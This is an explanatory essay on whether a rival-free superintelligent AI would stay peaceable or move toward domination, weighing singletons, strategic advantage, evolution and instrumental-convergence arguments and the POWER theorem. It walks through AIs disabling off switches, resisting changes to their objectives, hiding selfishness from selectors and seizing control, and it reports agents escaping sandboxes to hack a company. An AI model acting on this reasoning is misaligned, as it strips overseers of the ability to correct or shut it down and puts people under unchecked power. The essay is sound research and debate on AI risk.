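# Would a single powerful AI without rivals be peaceable, or would it move toward domination?

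## What "alone" and "domination" mean

People who study AI safety have long disagreed about how an AI far more capable than any other would behave. Some expect it to be peaceable, because they think competition makes agents aggressive and an AI with no competitors would have little reason to fight. Others expect it to take control of the world, because control helps with almost any goal and nobody could stop it.

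In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an AI well beyond human ability, would have uses for more resources even without competitors. It could use spare matter and energy to think faster, run for longer or build defences. People pile up wealth largely for social reasons, such as status, friends and influence, but Bostrom called it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that an AI outside a competitive social world would want little, perhaps only enough computing power to run its own mind. His argument concerns resources. An AI could gather a great deal of matter in deep space and rule nobody, so concluding that it would move toward domination requires at least one further step.

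Some of the disagreement comes from people using the same words differently. A lone AI is one far more capable than any other AI, in a world where humans still exist. A rival is any other agent strong enough to block, harm or replace it. People with a working off switch therefore count as rivals, so a lone AI can still have rivals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. A peaceable AI leaves others alive, free and able to decide their own affairs, without being forced to.

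### The singleton

Writers on this subject often call a supreme AI a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

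The concept covers much more than an AI ruler. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine. Even a universal moral code could qualify if its followers reliably enforced it on one another. A singleton may contain many kinds of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few conditions, such as basic security, and leave the rest to its inhabitants, who might hardly notice it. Bostrom warned against assuming that every singleton would micromanage or try to expand its powers. At the other extreme, according to the *Singleton* entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, a singleton might wipe out civilisation on coming to power.

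A singleton is supreme by definition, so it makes little sense to ask whether it would seek supremacy. The open questions are whether a lone AI would make itself a singleton and how it would then use that position. Domination, in the sense that worries most people here, is ruling others in ways they cannot refuse or undo. A singleton need not rule this way. In a world republic, for example, no outsider can challenge the government, but citizens can vote its leaders out.

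The essay *Paths to singleton* treats singletons as permanent, on the grounds that any established singleton would have both the motive and the ability to suppress agents of similar power. That may be right, but the essay assumes that every agent with goals tries to maximise its resources and minimise threats, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

### Having an advantage and using it

A lone AI may not be able to take over the world. That ability is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) quotes his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

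Whether a technology gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the world around it. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that one that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be worth little now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it. For this reason, Sotala added a weaker concept, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. An AI with only this weaker advantage could do terrible damage and still be unable to rule afterwards.

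Being able to take over is also different from doing it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and some prominent people wanted it to use the lead while it lasted. According to Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, the mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported preventive nuclear war. In 1946 the American government tried a milder course, the Baruch plan, which would have placed nuclear weapons under an international agency. The plan failed, and the monopoly did not produce a singleton.

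This precedent is a doubtful guide to how an AI would behave. States usually fear losing what they hold more than they value a comparable gain. Their leaders have to worry about factions at home, and a first strike in the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people. According to Walker, Bostrom argues that an AI might have none of these restraints, since it could be indifferent to risk, free of internal factions, and able to disarm its opponents without bloodshed. These are good reasons not to infer an AI's restraint from American restraint, but they don't show that an AI would have a motive to seek domination.

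Some writers include the will to act in the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how a state or other actor might gain such a lead, counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the "plausible political will" to use it. This makes sense for analyzing weapons, because a plan that nobody would carry out hardly changes the balance of power. But people disagree about whether a lone AI would have the will to dominate, and Bostrom's narrower usage, which covers only the ability, leaves that question open.

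### Three ways of being alone

"No competition" can describe three different situations. In the mildest, people can still switch off the lone AI. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) represents this situation with a simple Markov decision process, in which an agent moves from one state to another in steps, choosing an action at each step. While the AI remains under human control, its overseers shut it down permanently with probability *p* at each step. The AI can also choose an action called Confront, an attempt to take control from them irreversibly, for example by disabling the off switch. If it succeeds, nobody can deactivate it. The conflict in this model is between the AI and its overseers, so it can arise without a second AI.

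A lone AI with a decisive strategic advantage faces people who may object to what it does but cannot stop it. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) shows why this loss of human control is separate from a lack of competitors. Thompson imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals and is punished. It will therefore buy the zinc if people can credibly threaten to punish theft.

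Thompson then takes the sanctions away but leaves several powerful AIs in the world, so that people can flee from one to another. Next, he removes the other AIs and traps the humans with a single one. Humans can therefore lose the power to punish an AI while still being able to escape to its competitor. The reverse is also possible, because an AI with no peer may still answer to a court.

Thompson's zinc buyer also shows why good conduct is weak evidence of a peaceable character. The AI pays for its zinc because stealing it would leave the AI worse off, but from outside nobody could tell it apart from an AI that respects property. An AI can also dominate people without causing a catastrophe. If humans are trapped, Thompson expects a sufficiently patient AI to behave like a rational autocrat, taking some of what people produce and leaving them enough to go on producing, which would be far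 better than extinction.

The remaining situation is complete isolation, in which no other agent of any kind is within reach. The phrase "within reach" comes from Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Under that definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were close enough to matter. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. An AI in complete isolation could still change its surroundings, but it would have nobody to dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes domination as a social power that exists between agents, so bad weather dominates the people at its mercy only in a figurative sense.

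An AI could move from one of these situations to another. Confront, for example, is a way to get from the off switch to the decisive advantage. Whoever holds that advantage could also use it to keep others from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a leading actor might forcibly stop every other AI programme and thereby make its dominance permanent. So an AI may already be alone when it takes over, or may become alone by taking over.

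Other agents can be competitors, threats, or merely present, but the hope that a lone AI would be peaceable often rests on treating other agents and competitors as the same thing. Agents compete when each wants something that both cannot have. An agent is a threat if it can harm or stop another, whether or not it wants the same things. An overseer who can switch an AI off is a threat to it even if the overseer wants none of its resources. An agent that is merely present may still use land and energy that the AI could use for its own goals. Bostrom made this distinction in a footnote to his 2012 paper, where he wrote that humans might be threats to a superintelligence but are certainly physical resources.

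Without competing AIs, there is one less source of conflict, and sometimes an important one. Sotala describes two AIs that could each win a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. Each has reason to strike early, even at poor odds, in case the other moves first. A lone AI does not have this reason to strike early, but people may still be able to stop it, and it shares the world with people who use resources.

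### Four things called domination

In everyday speech, someone who dominates others often enjoys it. An AI could in principle have command over others as one of its final goals, but intelligence doesn't require this. Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not care at all about reputation, group loyalty or the other concerns of a social animal. People who say that a lone AI would have no lust for power usually mean that it wouldn't want command over others for its own sake.

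An AI might also seek control as a means to something else. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro wrote that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", such as tendencies to protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom thought the word "drives" was misleading. Most adults in modern societies file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because the consequences of not filing would get in the way of things they care about. An AI might similarly take over a country because doing so helped it achieve other goals, so an argument that AIs lack ambition does not rule out a takeover.

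Some control benefits the people under it, or is at least meant to. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for one version, in which people use an AI with good values to halt all competing, possibly unsafe AI projects. Whether such control counts as domination depends partly on consent. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they take. The players have agreed to this, and it serves their careers and wellbeing. Bales concludes that the coach has power over them without disempowering them, and reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over others. An AI that stopped everyone else's research overnight might mean as well as the coach does, but the researchers would not have agreed to it.

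Finally, power may count as domination even if its holder never uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, quoted in Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2019), holds that anyone who can interfere arbitrarily in certain of another person's choices has dominating power over that person. On this account, a slaveholder who leaves the enslaved alone still dominates them. Other philosophers find the account too broad. The Stanford entry raises the question of whether it would still be a story of European domination if Columbus had only sailed along the coast of the Americas and never landed.

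If Pettit is right, a lone AI with a decisive strategic advantage dominates humanity as soon as it has that advantage, however kindly it behaves. This would answer the main question in one of the three situations. Bales finds it plausible that powerful enough AI systems would dominate humanity even without using their power, and so turns to the harder question of whether they would use it. It is clearer to call the mere ability to rule "unchecked power" and keep "domination" for actual rule. Whether unchecked power is wrong in itself is a separate moral question.

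People can also lose a great deal without being ruled. Bales describes AI systems that leave humans unable to get food and shelter or build meaningful lives, and others that take over the decisions shaping civilisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people could lose control if an AI wrecked the systems that supply their food, even if the AI gained no control itself. An AI with no wish to govern anyone may therefore still be far from peaceable.

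### An AI that runs a power grid

Suppose a national utility gives a lone AI control of its grid and one final goal, which is to minimize the hours customers go without power over the next ten years.

At the start, no other AI comes near it in ability, but the engineers can still switch it off. The utility reviews its software from time to time. If the chance of a permanent shutdown is 1 per cent a month, the AI has only about a 30 per cent chance of still being in charge after ten years. If it expects its replacement to run the grid less well, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, even though it has never cared about its own survival. It also has reasons to cooperate, because an attempt to disable the switch might fail and a struggle with the utility would probably cause blackouts. Even after ten years of perfect obedience, the engineers might not know which of these reasons explained it.

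If the AI had a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could switch it off, but its customers would still get in its way. They all turn on their air conditioners on the same hot evening, elect ministers who close power stations, and live on land where the AI could put turbines. It might work around them, and it would if its goals also gave enough weight to their freedom. With the goal it actually has, it might take over the energy ministry because elections make supply harder to plan, which would be control as a means. If the utility had also told it to look after public health, it might ration electricity at night so that people slept more, believing that this helped them. Nothing in its instructions suggests that it would enjoy giving orders. Even if it controlled only the grid, it would have unchecked power over everyone who depended on the grid.

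In complete isolation there are no customers, perhaps because they have died out or moved beyond the AI's reach. The AI has nobody to dominate, and customers go without power for zero hours, which is a perfect result by the utility's chosen measure. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage and the same badly worded goal could achieve that result by getting rid of the customers.

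## Does a wish to dominate come only from evolution?

A lone AI might be peaceable because it has no ancestors who competed for rank and mates. On this view, people who want command over others for its own sake inherited that wish from such ancestors. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for Scientific American.

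Zador and LeCun describe intelligence as the ability to learn and to use what is learned to reach a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence also helped individuals gain rank, and rank helped them have offspring, so people easily assume that a very intelligent being will want to rule. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so according to Zador and LeCun, these systems had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them. The two conclude that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world.

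The best-supported part of this argument is that intelligence and ambition are separate. LeCun repeated the point later, as head of AI at Meta, in a post that The Decoder's *'Apex species'* describes. He wrote that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that people could design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member". He also expected humans to stay on top because they are the ones who want to dominate. But wanting to dominate is not enough to keep humans in charge of a far more capable agent.

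### Elephants and orangutans

The article's subtitle describes a survival instinct "that leads to the impulse to dominate others", but its own animal examples count against that link. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to females. All of these animals try to stay alive, so a survival instinct is not enough to make an animal domineering. In these examples, animals fight for dominance when winning brings them mates.

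LeCun made a second argument from orangutans in an online debate about the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had objected that a robot sent to fetch coffee could have reason to disable anyone able to switch it off, even without any instinct. LeCun answered that goals adopted as a means to something else drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't non-social animals such as orangutans dominate each other?

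One likely reason orangutans don't rule others is that they would gain very little from it. An orangutan can eat only so much fruit, it has no way to store the rest, and a subordinate living alone elsewhere in the forest could do little for it. Orangutans also live among others of about their own strength, so a fight is dangerous. An AI could use far more matter and energy than an animal can. Orangutans show that a clever animal can live without ruling others, which refutes the idea that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate. But they are weak evidence about an agent that could gain a great deal from control at little risk.

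### LeCun's view in 2026

LeCun has not become more worried since then. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* after several incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits. In one, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain such agents, and said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He is unworried even though he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain, as he said in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

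In these recent statements, LeCun relies more on engineering than on evolution. On a visit to Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean news report). He argued that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that progress is gradual, and that suitable safety standards would make developing AI safer than building jets. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design".

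He had also mentioned safeguards in 2019, so this is a change of emphasis, but it affects the argument. If AIs have no wish to dominate because they never evolved, that is true whoever builds them. But if they lack it because engineers gave them the right objectives, an AI from a careless developer might have it.

### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI is subject to natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he points out that natural selection does not require genes. He uses three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development seems to satisfy all three. Companies and armies want different systems for different jobs, developers base new systems on old ones or imitate their competitors,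 and users adopt some systems and drop others.

Hendrycks then argues that selfish AIs will spread fastest. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do everything the first can and a few more things, so it will sometimes get better results, and competitors will copy it. Similarly, a firm will hesitate to switch off an AI that its daily operations depend on, so that AI is more likely to survive than one that is easy to remove. This can happen even if nobody wants it, since a manager may prefer a more scrupulous AI and still buy the other one because competitors have it. It could also happen quickly, because AI generations can be far shorter than human ones.

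Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an AI's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job has often behaved selfishly in this sense, but that doesn't mean it wants to rule. Hendrycks distinguishes selfishness from seeking power, and notes that elephants evolve to be smaller and less powerful where they have no predators. Natural selection could therefore produce many AIs that are good at persisting and spreading without producing any that want to command others.

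### Breeders and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they don't think selfishness follows. They argue that dog breeding satisfies the same conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from breeding. Selection in the wild is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight decides which animals reproduce, and it tends to produce selfish creatures. When people select, the result depends on what they want. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AIs undergo it, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

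Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and feral if they escape that control. By this standard, Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated, since people decide which systems to develop and release. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild with other language models. They add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select its AIs for being lethal.

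Hendrycks had already considered the distinction between natural and artificial selection and found it unhelpful, because companies in a race are not free to choose. If they select whatever keeps them competitive, competition determines what gets selected. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

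The aviation example shows that competition need not reward recklessness. But everybody notices a plane crash, whereas an AI's tendency to gather power may stay hidden until it has a chance to act on it. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which fits this problem.

They also discuss AIs that understand how people are selecting them and hide their selfishness to pass. They reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to the claim that deception creates selfishness, but selection can go wrong without deliberate deception. A breeder who gets rid of every dog that bites in front of him will end up with some gentle dogs and some that bite only when he is away.

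Selection for selfishness requires more than Lewontin's conditions. Selfish AIs must also spread faster at least partly because they are selfish, and people must fail to stop them over many generations.

| What selection for selfishness needs | Does AI development meet it? |
|---|---|
| AIs differ from one another | Yes |
| New AIs resemble earlier ones | Yes, although developers sometimes make large changes at once |
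| Some kinds of AI spread faster than others | Yes |
| Selfishness itself helps an AI to spread | Sometimes; less so where buyers, courts or regulators notice and punish it |
| People with foresight do not control which AIs spread | Largely not met while people decide what to build and release; met if AIs copy themselves unsupervised |
| The process runs for many generations | Possible, since AI generations can be short, but developers can intervene along the way |

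The entry on human control could change if AIs started copying themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous. But they think that even then, highly intelligent AIs might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection.

### Selection before the AI is alone

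Once an AI has no competitors, natural selection among AIs stops. The Price equation, a general formula for evolution that Hendrycks uses in his argument, makes this precise. Let *z* measure a trait, such as how eagerly an AI acquires resources, and let *w* be the number of successors the AI leaves. From one generation to the next, the average value of *z* changes by

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

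Here *w̄* is the average number of successors, and Δ*z* is the difference between an AI and its successors. The covariance term represents selection and is positive when more acquisitive AIs leave more successors. The other term represents changes between one version and the next, for example because developers retrain the AI. If there is only one AI, the covariance is zero, so any further change must come from retraining or from the AI altering itself.

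This supports part of the case for a peaceable lone AI, since an AI that never had competitors would avoid the selection that worries Hendrycks. He imagines a similar case in which a fictional lab, OpenMind, discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and dominates the field, so that its trustworthy researchers shape most or all later AIs. He considers this highly improbable because he expects many AIs to improve gradually side by side. If he is right, a lone AI would probably have won a race, and it would still have the traits that helped it win.

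Those traits would not disappear when the race ended. Hendrycks notes that people still crave sugar and fat, even where food is plentiful, because their ancestors lived with scarcity. Elephants that no longer face predators evolve smaller bodies only over many generations, and a lone AI might have no further generations.

An invented example shows how much the race could matter. Suppose one AI in a hundred is unusually acquisitive, and in each round such AIs leave 10 per cent more successors than the others. After 50 rounds they make up 54 per cent of all AIs, and after 100 rounds 99 per cent. If one AI then takes a permanent lead, it will almost certainly be acquisitive, even though selection has stopped.

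Now suppose developers find and scrap some of the acquisitive AIs in every round. If they catch 5 per cent each time, acquisitive AIs make up 45 per cent of the total after 100 rounds. If they catch 10 per cent, the share is 0.4 per cent, which is less than at the start. A small difference in how well developers detect the trait can therefore determine whether it spreads or becomes rarer.

A real race could also reward quite different traits. For example, customers and governments might give their business to the most reliable AI. Even an acquisitive winner would not necessarily want to rule anyone, since an AI can be greedy for computing power without wanting to give orders.

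Selection could also start again among copies of a lone AI. If the AI ran many slightly different copies of itself and let them compete for hardware, the more acquisitive ones might spread. An AI that understood this could choose which copies to keep, as a breeder does, but it might not keep the ones people would want.

### Motives learned from people

An AI might also pick up human motives without undergoing selection itself. Language models learn by predicting text, much of it written by people, who did evolve. That text includes accounts of office politics, generals' memoirs and science fiction. Zador and LeCun themselves mention the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew to save itself. A model that predicts such text well must be able to work out what an ambitious character would do next.

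A model can write an ambitious character without being ambitious itself, and developers train their models further to make them behave well. Experiments are needed to find out whether some of the ambition carries over into a model's own conduct. The fact that AI did not evolve doesn't rule this out, because AI could acquire people's evolved motives by copying people.

Animal breeding suggests that such a motive could be hard to remove. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular essay that makes the domestication argument, admits that thousands of years of breeding have not fully removed the instinct for self-preservation from cattle, sheep and pigs. It calls for AI developers to build systems without a hint of that instinct. Breeders started with wild animals that already had it, and developers who start with a model trained on human writing may have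 a similar problem if the model has learned to value its own survival rather than just to describe people who do.

Even if Zador and LeCun are right, they have ruled out only one motive for domination, the desire to command others for its own sake. An AI might still take control to achieve some other goal. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave that possibility out of their paper. LeCun's own explanation of the Hugging Face incident shows why it matters. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do". If so, they broke into another company's systems without any wish to dominate.

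## Control as a means to other goals

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that even an AI with a harmless goal could do harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, guard their goals against change, protect themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives a simpler version of the argument, about a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it should try to stay on.

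Bostrom developed the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis and named five widely useful means: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, though there are exceptions. For example, a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own.

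Control over people can follow from the items on Bostrom's list, although it is not one of them. People can switch an AI off or change its goals, and they own most of the resources within easy reach. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits. If it came to expect that destroying humanity would produce more, it would attack at once, although its goal had not changed.

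### The coffee robot

In Scientific American, Russell described a machine's self-preservation as "a logical consequence" of having a purpose, since a dead machine cannot fetch coffee. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a coffee, which is worth 1 to it, and there is a 0.1 probability that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. It will therefore disable the switch, even if the risk is only one in a million.

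Now suppose the designers subtract 0.2 whenever the robot disables its switch. Disabling it is then worth 0.8, so the robot leaves the switch alone. This is essentially LeCun's answer in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He compared an AI without such safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. He added that developers could change the objective when they noticed bad behaviour. As a last resort, they could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first, and he expected the specialised machine to win if the two had similar computing power. A lone AI has no machine of similar ability to face, so that last resort would not be available.

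Russell replied that the right terms are hard to specify. The coffee example shows one reason. If the task is worth *V*, the chance of a shutdown is *p* and the penalty for disabling the switch is *c*, the robot gains by disabling it whenever *pV* is greater than *c*. A penalty of 0.2 is enough to deter the robot when it is fetching coffee. If the same robot delivers medicine worth 5, *pV* is 0.5 and it disables the switch. The designers could make the penalty enormous, but the robot might then lock the kitchen door to keep people from reaching the switch, which would not incur the penalty.

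LeCun also cited Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He took this as evidence that people can correct a bad objective, while Russell thought it showed that capable people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective in the first place. Both were right about Facebook, but its software had no plan to prevent the correction. An AI that understood that its developers were about to change its objective could have a reason to stop them, because after the change it would do less to achieve its current one. If such an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the safeguards would have to be right before it did.

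Russell's own proposal was to make AI systems uncertain about what people want. Suppose the coffee robot wants to do what is good for its owner and believes that people switch it off only when the coffee would do harm, which counts as −1. Disabling the switch is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while leaving it alone is still worth 0.9, so the robot accepts shutdown without any penalty. But this works only if the robot cares about its owner's interests and trusts people to judge them better than it can.

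Zador thought that killing people would rarely be a robot's best way to protect its off switch. He argued that a robot of limited power would risk retaliation, while an all-powerful one could simply put a force field around the switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Everyone would survive in the force field example, but they would lose a way to refuse what the robot does.

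### Measuring power

Coffee and chess are only two goals. To find out what holds for most goals, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. Their measure, POWER, applies to Markov decision processes in which the agent collects a reward in each state. A reward function *R* assigns a reward to every state and stands for the agent's goal. The POWER of a state *s* is

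POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*R*, *s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience. A reward *t* steps away is worth γ to the power *t* times as much as the same reward now. *V*(*R*, *s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with goal *R* can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent had no control over where it started. E is an average over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. POWER therefore measures how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

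Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, tested the measure on a three-by-three grid, where the agent can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. Harris found that the centre has more POWER than the corners. The agent can reach any cell from the centre within two steps, but needs four to get from one corner to the opposite one.

If each cell's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of *n* cells has an average reward of *n*/(*n* + 1). We can use this to work out the values for very impatient and very patient agents by hand. A very impatient agent looks one step ahead, so it chooses among the cells it can reach in one step, including its current cell. A very patient agent can walk to the best of all nine cells and stay there.

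| Position | Choices for the next step | POWER, one step ahead | POWER, very patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Middle of an edge | 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Centre | 5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Permanently off | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

To a very patient agent, it hardly matters where on the grid it stands, because it can always move. Shutdown matters far more because it can't be undone.

### What the theorem proves

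Turner and colleagues wanted to show that most goals favour keeping options open. To define "most", they take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. They prove that if one choice opens up a set of possible futures that contains a copy of everything the other offers, it is optimal for at least as many shuffles as the other, and for strictly more if its extra options include one that could be uniquely best.

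Suppose the grid also has an off state that the agent can enter only at the start and can never leave, and ten different rewards are assigned to the ten states. The off state gets the highest reward in one tenth of the possible assignments. In the other nine tenths, an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown and go to the cell with the highest reward. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man. Most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts because a dead player can reach only one final state. This holds even though most of these functions are unrelated to the game's normal score.

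The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in and always acts optimally, and an environment with the necessary symmetry. It also gives every shuffle equal weight, although developers try to choose good goals. Even under these assumptions, the choice with more POWER is not always best. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to more final states than another and has a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the other, but it is a detour for most goals and is optimal only a third of the time.

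In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extended the result from agents that act optimally to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing their settings can direct them at different outcomes. He also showed that a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake. In the introduction, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

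That prediction goes well beyond the 2019 theorem. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they wrote that they did not yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower others. The grid contains only one agent, so it can have as much POWER as the rules allow without dominating anyone. Harris has extended the measure to two agents, so researchers can ask whether an increase in one agent's POWER reduces the other's.

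### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting an AI takeover needs a much stronger claim than its defenders have established. They have good grounds for saying that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. But those agents would not necessarily pursue power, because an agent usually has several goals and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Even agents that did pursue power might not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which the takeover argument requires them to do.

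Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does want his monthly salary, as most people do, but far fewer people seek great power at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He adds that most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

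This example is especially relevant to a lone AI because it includes the condition "even if he could get away with it." An AI with a decisive strategic advantage could get away with almost anything, so only its own values would hold it back. Thorstad's scruples act like a large penalty *c* in the coffee example. The best reply to him is that an AI's penalty might be much smaller, or zero.

How little an AI would have to care about people before it took their resources depends on its goal. Bostrom imagined an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would do this only if taking the resources harmed nothing else it cared about. Even a slight concern for the people affected would soon outweigh another recount. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible is more dangerous,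 because the extra digits it could compute with a whole planet's resources could outweigh a modest concern for people. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and asks for evidence that developers would build such an AI.

Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat faulty goals. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly a threat to humanity. In Russell's more alarming example, people ask an AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this case to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that advanced AI won't read its instructions so crudely. Turner's dissertation contains the obvious reply that an AI may know what people want and still not do it. GPT-4o's answer is good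 evidence that a model can recognise the moral problem, but weaker evidence about how a far more capable AI would act once nobody could stop it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power does not necessarily destroy its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. But states have often ruled peoples they did not destroy. Thorstad's objection concerns existential catastrophe, and an AI could dominate people without causing one.

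### Thorstad on the theorem

Thorstad also has three objections to the theorem itself. One is that avoiding shutdown is different from setting out to disempower people. An AI devoted to saving whales could also save more of them if it stayed on. This is correct, so catastrophe does not follow directly from the theorem. But an AI that had made itself impossible to switch off would already have taken an important form of control away from people, whatever it planned to do next.

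Another objection concerns how the theorem counts. Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states and the grid has nine, a patient agent will prefer Dreamland in ten out of eleven shuffles. Either developers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard 90 ways of counting sheep as much the same. If the second is true, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

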